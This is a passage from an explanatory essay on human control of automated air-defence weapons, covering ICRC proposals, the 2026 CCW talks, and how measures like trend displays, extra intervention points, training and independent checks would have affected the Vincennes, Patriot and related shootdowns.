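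The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. That requirement addresses the automatic Patriot, whose commanders could not say in advance which aircraft it might hit. It does not help with the Vincennes, because Rogers could foresee and limit the effects of his missiles very precisely and was wrong only about who was on board the plane.

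In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's requirements that systems be predictable, explainable and tested in realistic and varied conditions. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. That rule would protect a civilian bus that soldiers had briefly used, but it would not have prevented any of the three shootdowns, because each crew believed the target was a fighter or a missile, and the Tornado and the F-18 were military aircraft.

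The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with these elements. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The drafters will therefore start from a text in which states agree on many of the words but disagree about whether those words create any duties, and any one of the 128 parties can block the result.

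### What particular measures would fix and worsen

Showing trends, such as an arrow for a climbing aircraft, addresses the error on the Vincennes most directly. On the Patriot that fired at the Tornado, however, the same arrow would have shown a descent, which was one of the reasons the aircraft looked like a missile. Trends are also only as accurate as the track they are calculated from. If the F-18's track was false, showing its speed and direction could have made the supposed missile more convincing. Each added symbol also takes up space and attention.

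Giving operators more points at which to intervene, which Hawley found lacking in Patriot's automatic mode, would help prevent them from wrongly accepting the system's decisions. Suppose each point gives an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping a mistaken shot and a 2 per cent chance of stopping a correct one.

| Independent points of intervention | Mistaken shots stopped | Correct shots wrongly stopped |
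|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.9% |

Accounts of the 2003 war mention nine real missiles and at least nineteen false ones. With those numbers, three decision points would allow an average of 2.4 mistaken shots, compared with 9.5 for one point, and would let through about half a real missile. Against a raid of a hundred real missiles, they would let through about six, so the same design could be right in one war and disastrous in another. The points are also unlikely to be independent if the same person checks the same screen each time. What the operator has to decide at each point matters too, since none of the firing steps on the Vincennes required anyone to look at the altitude.

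Training operators on cases where the system is wrong should make them less likely to accept its errors, as teaching about automation bias did for Skitka's students. It could also lead them to expect too many errors. A trainee who sees a false missile in every fifth exercise may expect the same rate in a war where almost every missile is real. Instructors can limit this by teaching the system's particular weaknesses, which Bode and Watts include in their first condition, instead of general suspicion. Crews also need exercises in which the machine is right and a trusted colleague is wrong, as happened in 1988. The Gettysburg's crew needed to learn that a missing friendly reply means little when the equipment is faulty.

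An independent second check can catch both kinds of error, but independence is hard to arrange. In 1988 Admiral Less's agreement added no new evidence, and Carlson, who had his own radar and judged the track more accurately, kept quiet. It would be better for someone with a different sensor to identify the track before hearing what the first crew believes. The first crew would ask "What do you make of track 4131?" instead of "We have an F-14 inbound, do you agree?", because the second wording could influence the answer.

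Operators also need a rule for what to do when they get no reply or when the two checkers disagree. If they held fire whenever they got no reply, they would not take shots like the one at Flight 752, but an enemy could keep the battery from firing by jamming its radio. Requiring both checkers to agree also means missing more attackers, even when both are good at their job.

Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, recommends "tactical patience", which means accepting more risk to a machine to get a better look at the target. The idea suits the Tornado case, where waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. An anti-radiation missile homes on the radar, so much of the risk in waiting would have fallen on equipment, although the crew nearby might also have been hit. On a ship, waiting also puts a crew of several hundred at risk, as the attack on the Stark had shown.
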